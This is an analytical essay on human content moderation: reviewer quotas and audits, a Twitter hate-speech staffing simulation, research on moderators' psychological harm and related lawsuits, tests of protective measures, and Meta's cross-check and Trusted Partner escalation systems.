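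Some reviewers lobbied the auditors directly, although this was against the rules. One auditor, Randy, told Newton that reviewers had waited by his car and tried to intimidate him five or six times in a year. He began bringing a concealed gun to work. An auditor in that position might well restore a point to avoid trouble, which would raise measured agreement without anyone reconsidering the post. A Facebook spokeswoman said the accounts Newton had heard didn't reflect the daily experience of most contractors.

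### What a hard case costs the reviewer

For *To let content be or not be* (2025), Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 moderators in India about how they make decisions. Their article about the research, *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025), describes watching some of the moderators work by screen share. One moderator could remove a post in two steps but needed four to make it less visible. She skipped posts that needed the longer procedure, so posts such as impersonations often stayed up until someone else dealt with them.

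On some platforms the extra steps had the opposite effect, according to the University of Queensland, and moderators removed posts that they should only have made less visible. If each step takes two seconds, the two extra steps add up to about a fifth of a 19-second average. The button design made the milder penalty slower to apply, though whoever designed it probably didn't mean to make policy.

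Another moderator had instructions to remove every word that her software highlighted in yellow on a profile. The researchers watched her delete these words without considering the context. Moderators also reduced long guidelines to a short list of dos and don'ts that they could remember. A platform may therefore send a post to a person because it needs context, and the person may just apply a word list, more slowly than software would.

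Sixteen interviews can't show how often this happens, but the moderators had clear reasons to behave this way. Chatterjee and colleagues report that the moderators had to be fast and at least 95% accurate, and that one freelancer's work group got a message saying people who couldn't meet the targets could leave. *Engineered precarities* (2026), by Germany's development agency GIZ and India's Aapti Institute, found that speed and accuracy scores can lead to warnings or removal from the job. Some moderators told UNI Global Union that up to half their pay came from productivity bonuses, so slow decisions can also cost them money.

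Passing a case up also takes time. Miguel could raise his hand to call a subject matter expert to his desk. He had no formal quota, but managers asked him to explain himself when his daily count fell into the 200s. A reviewer who handles 1,500 items a day could make about 16 decisions in the time a five-minute conversation takes.

Audits give her little reason to ask. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that an auditor would disagree with her about the greeting. At Miguel's audit rate, the chance that anyone will check the decision is about 3.7%, so if she guesses, she has only about a 1.5% chance of losing a point. Asking will certainly take time. If she guesses, her decision looks like any other, and the platform never learns that she was unsure.

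The evidence on how quotas affect escalation is thin. Newton spoke to a dozen current and former employees at one site in 2019, and he doesn't report whether an escalated post counted towards their output or could count as an error. But every moderator he asked said that Cognizant's managers discouraged them from raising questions with Facebook, apparently because the managers feared annoying the client.

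Cognizant sometimes filled gaps in Facebook's standards itself. The standards didn't explicitly prohibit erotic asphyxiation, so a team leader decided that reviewers should allow images of choking unless the fingers pressed into the person's skin. Reviewers could then agree with each other and their auditors about a rule that Facebook might never have seen.

Discouraging reviewers from escalating cases could also affect which posts they see first. One of the queue formulas Facebook tested ranked cases partly by their estimated chance of needing escalation. If that estimate comes from past escalations, cases similar to those that reviewers didn't escalate will look less urgent.

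### Simulating a staff for Twitter

The pace a platform expects of its reviewers also determines how many it needs. Tonneau and colleagues estimated this for hate speech on Twitter, now X. They drew 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four countries where English was the main language on Twitter. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet under Twitter's policy at the time. About 0.29% were hateful, which implies roughly 225,000 hateful tweets a day in the eight languages. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online.

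They then simulated a queue in which reviewers start with the tweets that have the highest combination of hatefulness score and early engagement. The number of tweets the staff can review in a day is

tweets reviewed = moderators × tweets per hour × hours / reviewers per tweet.

In the main version of the simulation, three moderators judge each tweet, and each moderator judges 100 tweets an hour for eight hours. That is one judgment every 36 seconds, the fast end of Barrett's range. The simulation assumes that moderators remove every hateful tweet they see before it does more harm.

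For staffing, Tonneau and colleagues used the moderator counts that X reported in late 2023 and assumed that 31% of the work concerned hate speech. This staff would have prevented 24.5% of exposure to hateful tweets, on average, across the six languages with published counts. It would have made a meaningful difference in English, French and German and almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Preventing most exposure would have taken roughly 1,000 moderators in German and at least ten times as many in Arabic, because the two languages differed in the number of tweets and in how well the software ranked them.

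The next table gives the staff and wages needed to prevent 80% of exposure. The percentages are shares of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

| Reviewers per tweet | Seconds per judgment | Moderators, all eight languages | Cost, English | Cost, German | Cost, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 | 21,665 | 1.3% | $20.7 million | 7.9% |
| 3 | 24 | 14,443 | 0.9% | $13.8 million | 5.3% |
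| 3 | 18 | 10,832 | 0.7% | $10.3 million | 4.0% |
| 1 | 36 | 7,222 | 0.4% | $6.9 million | 2.6% |
| 1 | 24 | 4,814 | 0.3% | $4.6 million | 1.8% |
| 1 | 18 | 3,611 | 0.2% | $3.4 million | 1.3% |

For English, even the most expensive version costs much less than the maximum fine under Britain's Online Safety Act, which is 10% of turnover. For German, it costs less than half the €50 million maximum under the German law then in force. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. They call the staffing estimate an upper bound, since platforms usually use fewer reviewers per post. But the costs include only wages, which they set at $20 an hour for English and as little as $4.53 for Arabic, and not management, training or infrastructure.

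These sensitivity checks leave out the effect of speed on accuracy, which matters most for a quota. Moving from the first row to the last cuts the staff by five-sixths, and the simulation shows no loss of quality because it assumes perfect decisions at any speed. In the earlier example of majority voting, a single reviewer was wrong on 10% of posts and three reviewers together on 2.8%, even before anyone sped up. A manager could use this table to calculate the savings from a faster quota, but not the number of mistakes.

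The simulation doesn't count wrongly removed tweets. In the main version, staff would review about 5.8 million tweets a day, at least 5.5 million of them not hateful. Wrongly removing 1% of those would mean at least 55,000 mistakes a day. The labellers agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.50), so a 1% error rate may be optimistic.

The measure of exposure also has a problem, because the simulation ranks tweets partly by the interactions they received in their first ten minutes and then counts those same interactions as prevented. Real reviewers couldn't undo attention a tweet had already received, so the result depends on early interactions predicting later ones well.

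Aiming to reduce exposure is a value judgment. Two-thirds of hateful tweets got no interactions in the first ten minutes, and reviewing 80% of all hateful tweets would cost 16.6% of revenue, compared with 7.9% under the exposure target. A platform can save a lot of money by ignoring tweets that hardly anyone sees, but an abusive reply may do harm even if only one person reads it.

### Quotas that leave room for doubt

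Platforms still have good reason to measure speed, because posts can do harm or stay wrongly removed while they wait for review. The simulation probably overstates what a larger staff could achieve, but it is surely right that a slow team leaves more posts unread.

Review that nobody measures can also be arbitrary. In Phoenix, some reviewers came to believe the conspiracy theories they were supposed to moderate, including claims about the Parkland school shooting. Users need some protection from a reviewer who believes a massacre was staged, and an audit may provide it. But one of the Phoenix auditors was telling colleagues the Earth was flat, so auditors can be unreliable too.

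Scores can become part of disputes between reviewers and their employers, though in principle they could also protect reviewers from unfair managers. TimesLIVE's *Big tech content moderators unite to tackle mental trauma* (2025) reports that 15 workers in Turkey were suing Telus, a contractor, and said it had dismissed them after they organised a union. Telus pointed to a labour ministry report that found the dismissals were based on performance. Three former moderators in Phoenix told Newton that remedial training for people with low scores was often a pretext for getting rid of them.

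UNI Global Union wants targets that depend on the complexity of the content, with no quotas for the most disturbing material. It also wants people, not automated systems, to evaluate performance. A platform could vary targets by complexity with time bands, such as 12 seconds for suspected spam and two minutes for a possible slur. In seven hours of work, a reviewer could then handle 1,000 suspected spam posts and 110 possible slurs. This total of 1,110 is well below 1,500 items, so the platform would need more staff or would have to leave more posts unreviewed.

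Someone also has to assign the time bands before anyone has read the posts. The software can recognise a listed slur but can't tell whether a case will be hard, so an obvious insult would get two minutes and a subtle threat might get twelve seconds. Reviewers need to be able to move a post to a slower band themselves. Chatterjee and colleagues also suggest separate queues for different violations and the same number of steps for each type of action. Equal steps should be easy to implement and would stop reviewers from choosing a penalty because it is quicker.

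Another option is to stop timing a reviewer when she escalates a post and leave that post out of her accuracy score. This removes the penalty for escalating but also makes it tempting to escalate anything tedious. If 1,000 reviewers each handled 1,500 posts a day and escalated 2% of them, specialists would receive 30,000 posts a day. A platform could check a sample of escalations and talk to reviewers who often escalate obvious cases, as long as it doesn't turn the results into another target.

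Two auditors could also judge each sampled post separately, without seeing the reviewer's decision, which would count as an error only if both disagreed with it. If the auditors disagreed with each other, the post would go to the policy team and nobody would lose a point. This would roughly double the cost of auditing, and it wouldn't catch mistakes that both auditors share. But a reviewer would no longer lose points because of which of two reasonable auditors happened to check her work.

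Dropping a formal quota may achieve little by itself. Miguel didn't have one but still had to explain a slow day. A sympathetic supervisor may make more difference. An expert told GIZ about a firm where a worker under strain was able to discuss a lighter workload with such a supervisor.

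## Protecting reviewers from psychological harm

A lighter workload also means reviewers see fewer disturbing posts. Most of what they see is mild, but moderators for TikTok, YouTube and Meta have also reported watching beheadings, cannibalism and child sexual abuse, according to *The Repost* (2026), a newsletter from RMIT, an Australian university. Unlike users, who can scroll past such a video, moderators may have to watch it to the end to find out where it breaks a rule.

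Secondary trauma, which therapists and police officers also experience, is distress from repeated contact with other people's suffering. It can resemble post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), with intrusive memories, fear, and avoidance of reminders of the event. The American diagnostic manual allows a diagnosis of PTSD after repeated exposure through a screen if the exposure was part of the person's work.

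*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a 35-year-old woman who came to a Barcelona clinic after moderating for five years. She had no psychiatric history, but for a year she had been having panic attacks every day, along with nightmares, images from her work that she couldn't shut out, and an intense fear for her son's safety. Therapy and an antidepressant helped only partly. Because this is a single case, it can't show how common such symptoms are among moderators.

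### How many moderators are unwell

Spence and DeMarco surveyed moderators at an international entertainment company, and 160 of about 200 took part. They wanted to check the results of an earlier survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, which had recruited people anonymously online. Nobody knows how many moderators saw that survey and ignored it, or whether everyone who answered was a moderator.

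Both surveys measured general distress with the CORE-10, which has ten questions about the past week and a total score from 0 to 40. A score of 13 or more suggests depression. Both surveys also used a seven-question wellbeing scale. To measure secondary trauma, the 2025 survey asked people how far they agreed with 17 statements, for example that most people aren't trustworthy.

| | Earlier online survey | 2025 company survey |
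|---|---|---|
| Moderate to severe distress | 34.6% | 24.4% |
| CORE-10 score of 13 or more | 47.6% | 33.8% |
| Low wellbeing | 27.4% | 28.8% |

The company's moderators were younger and mostly in Asia, while the largest group in the earlier survey was in Europe. Both surveys found high distress, which makes it less likely that the first result was due to who happened to respond. Moderators at the company averaged 10.7 on the CORE-10, compared with 4.7 in a sample of the general population. But 17.2% of students in another study had moderate to severe distress, so the gap depends a lot on the comparison group. Neither survey measured distress before people started the job.

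Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher for psychological distress on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and nearly 9 points higher for secondary trauma. The weekly or monthly group scored almost the same as people who saw it less often. Daily exposure seems harmful, but the survey measured exposure to material that people themselves found distressing. Someone who is already unwell may find more posts distressing, which would produce the same pattern. Of the 46 people with daily exposure, 16 had healthy or low distress scores.

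Moderators who coped by tackling problems directly were less distressed, and those who relied on denial, drink or drugs were more distressed. Here too the cause could run either way, since distress may drive people to drink. For emotional coping, such as seeking comfort from others, the paper reports lower distress in one sentence and higher distress in the next, so it's hard to conclude anything about it.

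### A high score is not a diagnosis

A screening questionnaire is designed to miss few people who are ill, so it usually also flags many who aren't. Suppose 5% of moderators have PTSD, and a questionnaire flags 80% of them and 20% of everyone else. It would flag 23% of moderators, and only about one in six of those would have PTSD.

In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave both questionnaires and clinical interviews to 19 American moderators and to 26 people who worked in technical support or labelled data, which allowed a direct comparison.

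| | Moderators | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | 5.3% | 0% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Any current mood disorder, by interview | 15.8% | 0% |

The questionnaire flagged five of the 19 moderators for PTSD, and the interviewers diagnosed one. One case is far too few for a good estimate, and is consistent with a true rate anywhere from nearly zero to about 26%. The study also based its claim that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder on very few cases, with three among the moderators and none in the other group.

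The interviews still showed a difference between the groups that wasn't clear from the questionnaires. Interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms at about 5 out of 80 on average, which is mild, and the comparison group's at almost zero. More than half of the moderators had experienced major depression at some point, compared with 27% of the comparison group, although some moderators may have had it before they took the job.

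Gauthier and colleagues also gave questionnaires to 166 moderators, recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About 26% scored above the cut-off for PTSD and 48.5% above the cut-off for depression. The number of hours moderators spent on distressing material each day didn't predict their symptoms. But most spent about four hours or less, so the study can't show the effect of eight hours a day.

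All these studies also share a sampling problem. Moderators with bad experiences may be keener to answer a survey, which would make the figures too high, while those who became too ill to work have already left, which would make them too low. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few very recent studies of moderators' wellbeing and little agreement on what they should measure. The evidence shows that many moderators are distressed and that some become seriously ill, but not how many became ill because of the work.

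### Settlements and lawsuits

Lawsuits have more often led to compensation for the harm than established who caused it. In the United States, Facebook settled *Scola v. Facebook* in 2020 for $52 million (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026, *No Evidence of Protection*) and agreed to provide counselling. Companies reportedly pay a single moderation contractor up to $500 million a year, about ten times the settlement. In 2024, however, a Spanish court ruled that a moderator's mental illness resulted from the job.

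The largest open dispute is in Kenya. Daniel Motaung, who had moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for the contractor Sama, sued in 2022, and about 185 other former moderators followed in 2023. Their complaints include low pay, union-busting and damage to their mental health. They want $1.6 billion, according to the Associated Press article *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026). Sama has said it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. Meta says it requires its contractors to pay above the industry standard and to have trained practitioners on site.

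Meta argued that it wasn't the moderators' employer and couldn't be sued in Kenya. Settlement talks collapsed in October 2023, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could face trial, as TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* reports. The same court refused to make the companies pay the moderators' salaries in the meantime.

The labour court then postponed rulings due on February 12, 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). In April, allAfrica reported a ruling in the moderators' favour, but the order it describes only requires a Meta director to answer questions about her written evidence. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) reports that the case was before the court again on October 19, and the dispute was still going in mid-November, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over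 Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026). None of these rulings decides whether Meta or Sama is liable. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* describes a suit by 30 former moderators seeking another 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings.

The Kenyan claims have drawn attention partly because of the diagnoses supporting them. RMIT reports that 140 former moderators were diagnosed with "severe" PTSD. A diagnosis is stronger evidence than a questionnaire score, but people who sue over their health aren't a random sample of moderators, so the figure can't be used to estimate the rate of severe PTSD among moderators in general.

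### What exposure does to judgment

Even a platform that cared only about the quality of its decisions would need to know how the work affects reviewers. In Phoenix, some reviewers came to believe the conspiracy theories they were moderating. One possible reason is the illusory truth effect, which is people's tendency to find a claim more believable if they have seen it before.

Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*. The participants were moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, who worked for the contractor TaskUs, where some of the researchers also worked. In the first experiment, 199 moderators read 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them false, and rated how interesting they were. After another task, they judged the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones.

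The moderators rated 45.3% of the new headlines as true and 48.5% of the repeated ones. Having read a headline once before raised that share by 3.2 percentage points, or 7.1% in relative terms. The rise was about the same for false headlines as for true ones, so the moderators' professional practice at judging posts hadn't protected them from this effect.

In a second experiment with 239 moderators, some rated the headlines for accuracy when they first saw them, and the others rated interest as before. Repetition made false headlines more believable to the moderators who had rated interest, but not to those who had rated accuracy. Larger experiments with the general public in India and the Philippines gave similar results.

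This is encouraging for reviewers who check facts, but most rules don't depend on whether a post is true. A reviewer looking for a slur or a threat has no reason to consider whether the writer's claims about immigrants are correct, so her work may be closer to rating interest than to rating accuracy. A platform could ask her for a quick accuracy judgment on posts that make factual claims, but her quota would have to allow time for it. Telling new staff that they will see a lot of false claims probably won't be enough. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* found no significant difference between experiments that warned people some statements might be false and experiments that didn't.

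The experiments measured belief soon after one exposure, not moderation decisions after a year of exposure. A reviewer can believe a false claim and still remove it because the rules require it. The danger is probably greater with ambiguous posts, where a reviewer who has come to share the writer's view may find the innocent reading more natural. Lin and colleagues also point out that such decisions could become training data for classifiers.

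Numbing could affect decisions as well. In earlier research that Spence and DeMarco cite, moderators described cynicism, desensitisation and detachment. A numb reviewer may apply a precise rule more consistently than an upset one. But if the rule depends on how cruel or frightening a post is, she has lost part of what she needs to judge it, and her reaction is a poor guide to how an ordinary user would feel. None of these studies compared decisions by numb or distressed reviewers with those by healthy ones, so the size of the problem is unknown.

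Turnover does more obvious harm. When a moderator leaves, the platform loses what she knew about local slang and past exceptions, and her replacement has to learn it under the same time pressure. At the company in the 2025 survey, about three-quarters of moderators had been in the role for two years or less, though that could partly reflect recent hiring.

### Testing the protections

Meta lets reviewers blur images or turn them grey. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments that tested whether this helps. In the first, 309 Americans judged 32 images, most of them disturbing. Each participant was randomly assigned to see the images all blurred, all grey or all unaltered. They reported their mood and anxiety before and after judging the images, then read a dull article for five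 minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind.

Neither blurring the images nor removing their colour reduced the harm. In all three groups, mood worsened and anxiety rose by about the same amount, and the images came back to people about as often. People who saw blurred images said they had put a lot of effort into imagining the missing details. This may explain why blurring didn't help, although the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

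In the second experiment, 365 people chose how to see the images. Only 110 chose blurred or grey images, and they did no better than the rest on mood, anxiety or the number of intrusive memories. They also rated those memories as more distressing, perhaps because people who were more sensitive had chosen the altered images. Yet many of them believed the alteration had helped, so a company that relied on staff feedback would have concluded that the tool worked.

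Altering the images didn't seem to make decisions less accurate. On 14 images that clearly broke the rules, every group in both experiments averaged at least 13.4 correct answers. But these were easy cases, and Lewitzka and colleagues had excluded anyone who got more than three wrong. The result is weak evidence about accuracy on borderline images, where the decision might depend on a blurred wound or facial expression.

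Few of the participants had worked as moderators, and the session was short. In an earlier trial that Lewitzka and colleagues review, real moderators used altered images for two weeks. Grey images increased positive feelings, blurred ones reduced them, and neither changed negative feelings. Letting people adjust the blur on each image may also work better than having them choose one setting for the whole session. Platforms shouldn't take the tools away from reviewers who like them, but they also shouldn't count the tools as a substitute for less exposure.

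Other simple remedies have done no better. Some guides tell journalists to imagine bulletproof glass between themselves and the screen. McDonough and colleagues tried this with 202 people and found no benefit. They also describe an experiment in which looking at pictures of baby animals during breaks made experienced moderators more stressed.

Resilience training takes more effort, and the evidence for it is harder to interpret. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) studied 311 moderators at TaskUs who could attend training during paid time. Attendees practised handling stress through games, role play and relaxation techniques. TaskUs designed the programme and employed both the participants and the researchers, although a separate team delivered the training.

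The paper's "18-month follow-up" refers to the period over which the surveys ran. At the third survey, participants had been in the job for 13.6 months on average, and only 131 of the 311 were left. Their secondary trauma scores hadn't changed significantly, going from 20.2 to 21.2 on a scale of 10 to 50. Burnout had risen by about 1.2 points on the same scale, and resilience and satisfaction from helping people had fallen slightly.

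These results could mean that the training prevented harm, or that moderators who stay for a year don't get much worse anyway, especially as TaskUs screens applicants for resilience before hiring them. Without a control group, it's impossible to tell. Judging by the published averages, the 180 people missing from the third survey had been more burned out at the second, scoring about 19.4 compared with 17.7 for the others. Some had started too late to take part a third time, but the difference suggests that the drop-out wasn't random.

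Savio and colleagues argue that it would be unethical to leave some moderators without support for the sake of a comparison. This is a good reason not to withhold counselling, but a company can still test a new programme fairly. It can start its teams in random order and compare those who have begun with those still waiting, while everyone keeps the existing support.

The 2025 survey offers some support for counselling. Moderators who used the company's wellbeing services had less secondary trauma, though not significantly less general distress. About 60% of all respondents said the services made them feel heard or valued. Nearly a third had at least some worry about confidentiality, and those people were considerably more distressed. A counsellor who reports to the employer may be of little use to a reviewer who fears for her job. Spence, in *The psychological impacts of content moderation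 on content moderators*, recommends teaching moderators about trauma and training the people who support them, but mainly because this has helped in comparable professions.

| Protection | Best available evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on exposure | Daily exposure goes with more distress and secondary trauma | Distressed people may report more exposure |
| Rotation to milder work | Weekly exposure goes with much less distress than daily exposure | No experiment with moderators has tested it |
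| Blurred or grey images | Two experiments found no reduction in harm | Few participants were moderators |
| Counselling | Users have less secondary trauma | Users may differ from other staff |
| Resilience training | Secondary trauma stays flat for those who remain | No control group, and high drop-out |
| Higher pay | None for mental health | Better-paid groups also differ in other ways |
| Right to refuse a post | None | Someone else may have to review it |

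The strongest case is for limiting how much disturbing material reviewers see, for example by rotating them to other work. The evidence is only correlational, but these limits reduce the exposure that causes the harm.

In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, 58% of the American moderators earned at least $90,000 a year, while 79% of the international group earned $30,000 or less. Yet about 26% of each group screened positive for PTSD. The comparison is crude, but it gives no reason to think that higher pay protects moderators from being harmed by what they see. Higher pay is still fair compensation for a risky job, and savings make it easier to leave before the work makes someone ill.

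A right to refuse a post is similar. Nobody seems to have tested it, but a reviewer's own judgment that she can't watch another video of a child the age of her own is more reliable than any scheduling software. The right does little good if each refusal lowers her output score. It also requires a second reviewer willing to take the post, or the least assertive person on the team will end up with the worst of the queue.

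The workplace may also matter. In both of Gauthier and colleagues' samples, moderators who thought their employer took wellbeing seriously were less depressed. In the international sample, those who had talked about their job with more people also had fewer symptoms. A strict confidentiality agreement could limit these conversations, and a company could loosen it at almost no cost.

### Who sees the worst posts

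Sending fewer posts to human reviewers doesn't necessarily protect those who remain. Suppose ten reviewers handle 10,000 posts a day, 300 of them disturbing, so each sees about 30 disturbing posts. Software then takes over 8,000 posts, nearly all of them mild, and leaves 2,000 for people, including 250 disturbing ones. If the platform keeps only two reviewers, each now sees 125 disturbing posts a day, more than four times as many as before, even though the total number of disturbing posts people see has fallen by a sixth.

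If the platform keeps all ten reviewers, each sees 25 disturbing posts and has five times as long for every decision. The harm therefore depends on what the platform does with the time it saves. Employing fewer reviewers saves wages, so a company has a strong reason to do that. Having people review random posts to check the software would also lower the share of disturbing posts in the queue, because most random posts are harmless.

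Separating the most disturbing posts from those that are hardest to judge also helps protect reviewers. A beheading video is horrible but usually easy to classify, so software can remove most copies without anyone watching them. Our greeting is hard to judge, but reading it won't traumatize anyone. Meta's plan to give AI more of the "repetitive reviews of graphic content" fits this distinction. A platform that ranks posts for human review mainly by severity works against it, because reviewers then see many disturbing posts that require little judgment.

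Some posts are both horrible and hard to judge, like the video of the beaten Egyptian protester for which YouTube made an exception. As software improves at the easy cases, such posts will make up more of what human reviewers see, and a blurred image or a quick glance is least likely to be enough to judge them.

A platform can spread these posts across many reviewers or give them to a few specialists. With 100 such videos a week, each of 100 reviewers would see one a week, while each of four specialists would see five every working day. In the 2025 survey, distress was higher with daily exposure but hardly differed between weekly and rarer exposure, which is some reason to spread the posts widely. Specialists know the exceptions better, though, and may decide faster and more consistently. A reasonable compromise is to have more specialists than the workload requires and let them spend most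 of the week on other cases. This is much easier in English than in a language with three reviewers, and Meta lists only one for Maltese.

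## Sending hard cases to specialists and policy teams

Passing a difficult post to a specialist improves the decision only if the specialist can do something frontline reviewers can't. At Meta, very few posts reach the specialists who can apply every rule and exception. In 2022, users had the best chance of their posts reaching these specialists if they were on a list that Meta kept.

### What specialists can do

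Context can reverse the meaning of a post. In one case the Oversight Board mentions, several human reviewers misjudged an Indigenous artist's work against hate, and Meta removed it. Meta recognised the mistake only when the Board raised the case.

One escalation-only rule bans violent threats against law enforcement officials. Another covers misinformation that could lead to imminent physical harm, which a reviewer can't recognise without knowing whether a claim is false and how people nearby are likely to react. In Internews' *Safety at Stake* (2023), a local organisation describes reporting posts that falsely linked a man to the Islamic State, one of them with a doctored photograph. Meta replied that the posts broke no rule, but took them down after the man was murdered and the organisation sent it a news article about the murder. This doesn't show that the posts led to his death, but they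 are the kind the misinformation rule is meant to cover.

Specialists can also make exceptions. YouTube made one in the public interest when it restored the video of the beaten Egyptian protester. Meta has an exception for posts that break only the wording of a rule, which would fit the headphones joke that Facebook's old test counted as a threat.

### Two tracks through cross-check

Cross-check, Meta's system of extra review before enforcement, became widely known in September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. Meta then asked the Oversight Board for advice, but fully answered only 58 of the Board's 74 questions and wouldn't reveal who was on the cross-check list.

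| In 2022 | Listed accounts | General track |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualified | Accounts that Meta had chosen in advance | Any flagged post that software ranked highly |
| While the post waited | It stayed up | It stayed up |
| If nobody reviewed it | It stayed up | Meta enforced the first decision after two to four days |
| Review under the full rules before removal | Always | Only if specialists had time left |
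| Reviewed posts that broke no rule | 30–90%, depending on the period | About 70–80% |

The list included governments, news organisations, celebrities and advertisers. Among other factors, Meta considered how senior the executives dealing with a mistaken removal would have to be. A single employee could add an account. A dedicated team made sure that eligible government officials were on the list, but Meta had no comprehensive system for finding journalists and human rights defenders.

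A listed user's post could get up to five reviews, counting the one that flagged it, as it moved from the Market Team to senior executives. Any reviewer after the first could end the process by clearing the post, but if the Market Team found a violation, it could only pass the post up a level.

Suppose each reviewer misjudges 10% of posts, independently of the others. If a forbidden post goes through the Market Team and the Early Response Team, there is a 19% chance that at least one of them will wrongly clear it. A harmless post comes down only if both are wrong, which happens 1% of the time. With all four later reviews, the chance of wrongly clearing a forbidden post rises to 34%, and the chance of removing a harmless one falls to 0.01%. Meta told the Board that it preferred to leave up too much of this content "due to the perception of censorship".

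In the earlier threshold calculation, this amounts to raising R, the harm from a wrongful removal, for certain users. But a large audience also raises L, the harm from leaving up a forbidden post, and cross-check gave L much less weight.

The delays made this worse. Decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average, about 12 days for posts from the United States, and about 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria. A large share of the posts were American, so the first two figures may cover different periods. One decision took 222 days. Meta says posts get most of their views soon after they are published, so removing one after a week or two achieved little.

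The Board cites press reports that the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted a video containing intimate images of another person without consent, and that people viewed it 56 million times before Meta removed it. Meta blamed a backlog for the delay. It told the Board that it had removed the content but had not disabled the account, which was the normal penalty. Meta later announced a deal for Neymar to stream games on Facebook.

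Meta introduced the general track in 2021 and extended it to all users in early 2022. Software ranked flagged posts by the sensitivity of the topic and the account, the likely audience, the severity of the penalty and the chance that the flag was a mistake. The Market Teams handled listed users' posts first and used their remaining time for the general queue, sometimes with help from contractors.

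If the posts that ran out of time resembled the ones people reviewed, at least 700 of every 1,000 broke no rule, and Meta enforced its decision against them anyway. The real number may be lower, since the ranking put likely mistakes first for review. Because it had too few reviewers, Meta left listed users' posts up for longer but took ordinary users' posts down without a second look.

### Unequal access to judgment

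Someone who could apply the full rules always reviewed a listed user's post before Meta acted against it. Ordinary users rarely got this review, since only about one flagged post in 10,000 got that far through cross-check. This disparity was the Oversight Board's most important finding. Meta had repeatedly said that the same policies applied to everyone, which the Board called misleading. The written rules were the same for everyone, but the exceptions were mostly available to people on the list.

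The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users, 20% of the accounts on the list and 42% of the posts that went through the list-based track. Meta's revenue per person there was about 12 times that in Asia-Pacific, and the Board thought financial incentives had shaped the system. Listed accounts in the two countries may have posted more than those elsewhere, but that wouldn't explain why the countries' share of listed accounts was more than twice their share of users.

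It is also unclear how much better the careful decisions were. Meta judged cross-check mainly by its overturn rate, the share of flagged posts that reviewers found to be within the rules. A high rate could mean the first decisions were bad or the reviewers were lenient towards important people. Meta could have tested which explanation was right by giving some of the same posts to specialists who didn't know the author was on a list. It gave the Board no evidence that it tracked the accuracy of cross-check decisions.

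### Meta's defence and later changes

Meta defended cross-check by saying it protects people whose posts its ordinary system often gets wrong, including journalists in conflict zones and people who repost abuse to condemn it. In its response to the Board, Meta said it had kept the contextual rules from larger groups of reviewers because quality and consistency suffered. That is plausible, because moderators under time pressure fall back on word lists. But reviewers can be consistent and wrong, and Meta hadn't shown that its specialists made these decisions more accurately.

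Meta agreed to carry out 11 of the Board's 32 numbered recommendations fully and 15 partly, rejected five, and said it would assess one. The labels are generous, since "implementing fully" included a promise to "evaluate possible solutions" for giving outside researchers access to data. Meta refused to mark listed accounts publicly or let people apply for the list, because it expected attackers to target the accounts and others to game the system. It also refused to publish how many views forbidden posts received while they waited for review. That figure has no obvious use to an attacker, and it would have been one of the best measures of the harm from delay.

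The Oversight Board reports that Meta has since cleared the backlog for listed users. In late 2024 Meta also moved regional teams into the final layer of review, which should help because specialists had been working from translations. But Meta acknowledged in its update for the second half of 2024 that those teams then had no time to look regularly for new people to add to the list. Its human rights and outreach staff can nominate people instead, although Meta won't publish how many it has added this way.

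In March 2025, Meta's cross-check teams asked the Oversight Board how they could cover more users. Turner (2025), in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, writes that one result was more investment in Dynamic Multi Review, which requires several reviews of some posts before a final decision. The number of reviews depends on factors such as views and potential harm. Meta's most specialised reviewers still handle highly sensitive posts, such as those about activism and journalism.

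This gives more users a second opinion, which should catch many mistakes, but it doesn't necessarily give them access to anyone who can use discretion. The Oversight Board has since credited Meta with addressing the bias in cross-check. That may be fair about the backlog, but Turner gives no newer number to compare with the earlier figure of one in 10,000.

### A channel for outside experts

Users can report a post or appeal a decision, but they normally can't take a case straight to a specialist. Meta gives selected outside organisations, which it calls Trusted Partners, a channel for doing so. In February 2023 it had 465 unpaid partners in 122 countries, from small local groups to international human rights organisations. They often have local knowledge that Meta's specialists lack.

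Meta told Internews, a non-profit that supports independent media, that partners' reports go to an escalations team that works around the clock. The team assesses urgency first. It brings in a native speaker if the post isn't in English, a misinformation expert if the post may be a harmful falsehood, and the policy team if the rules don't clearly settle the case. Meta said it generally expected to finish within one to five days.

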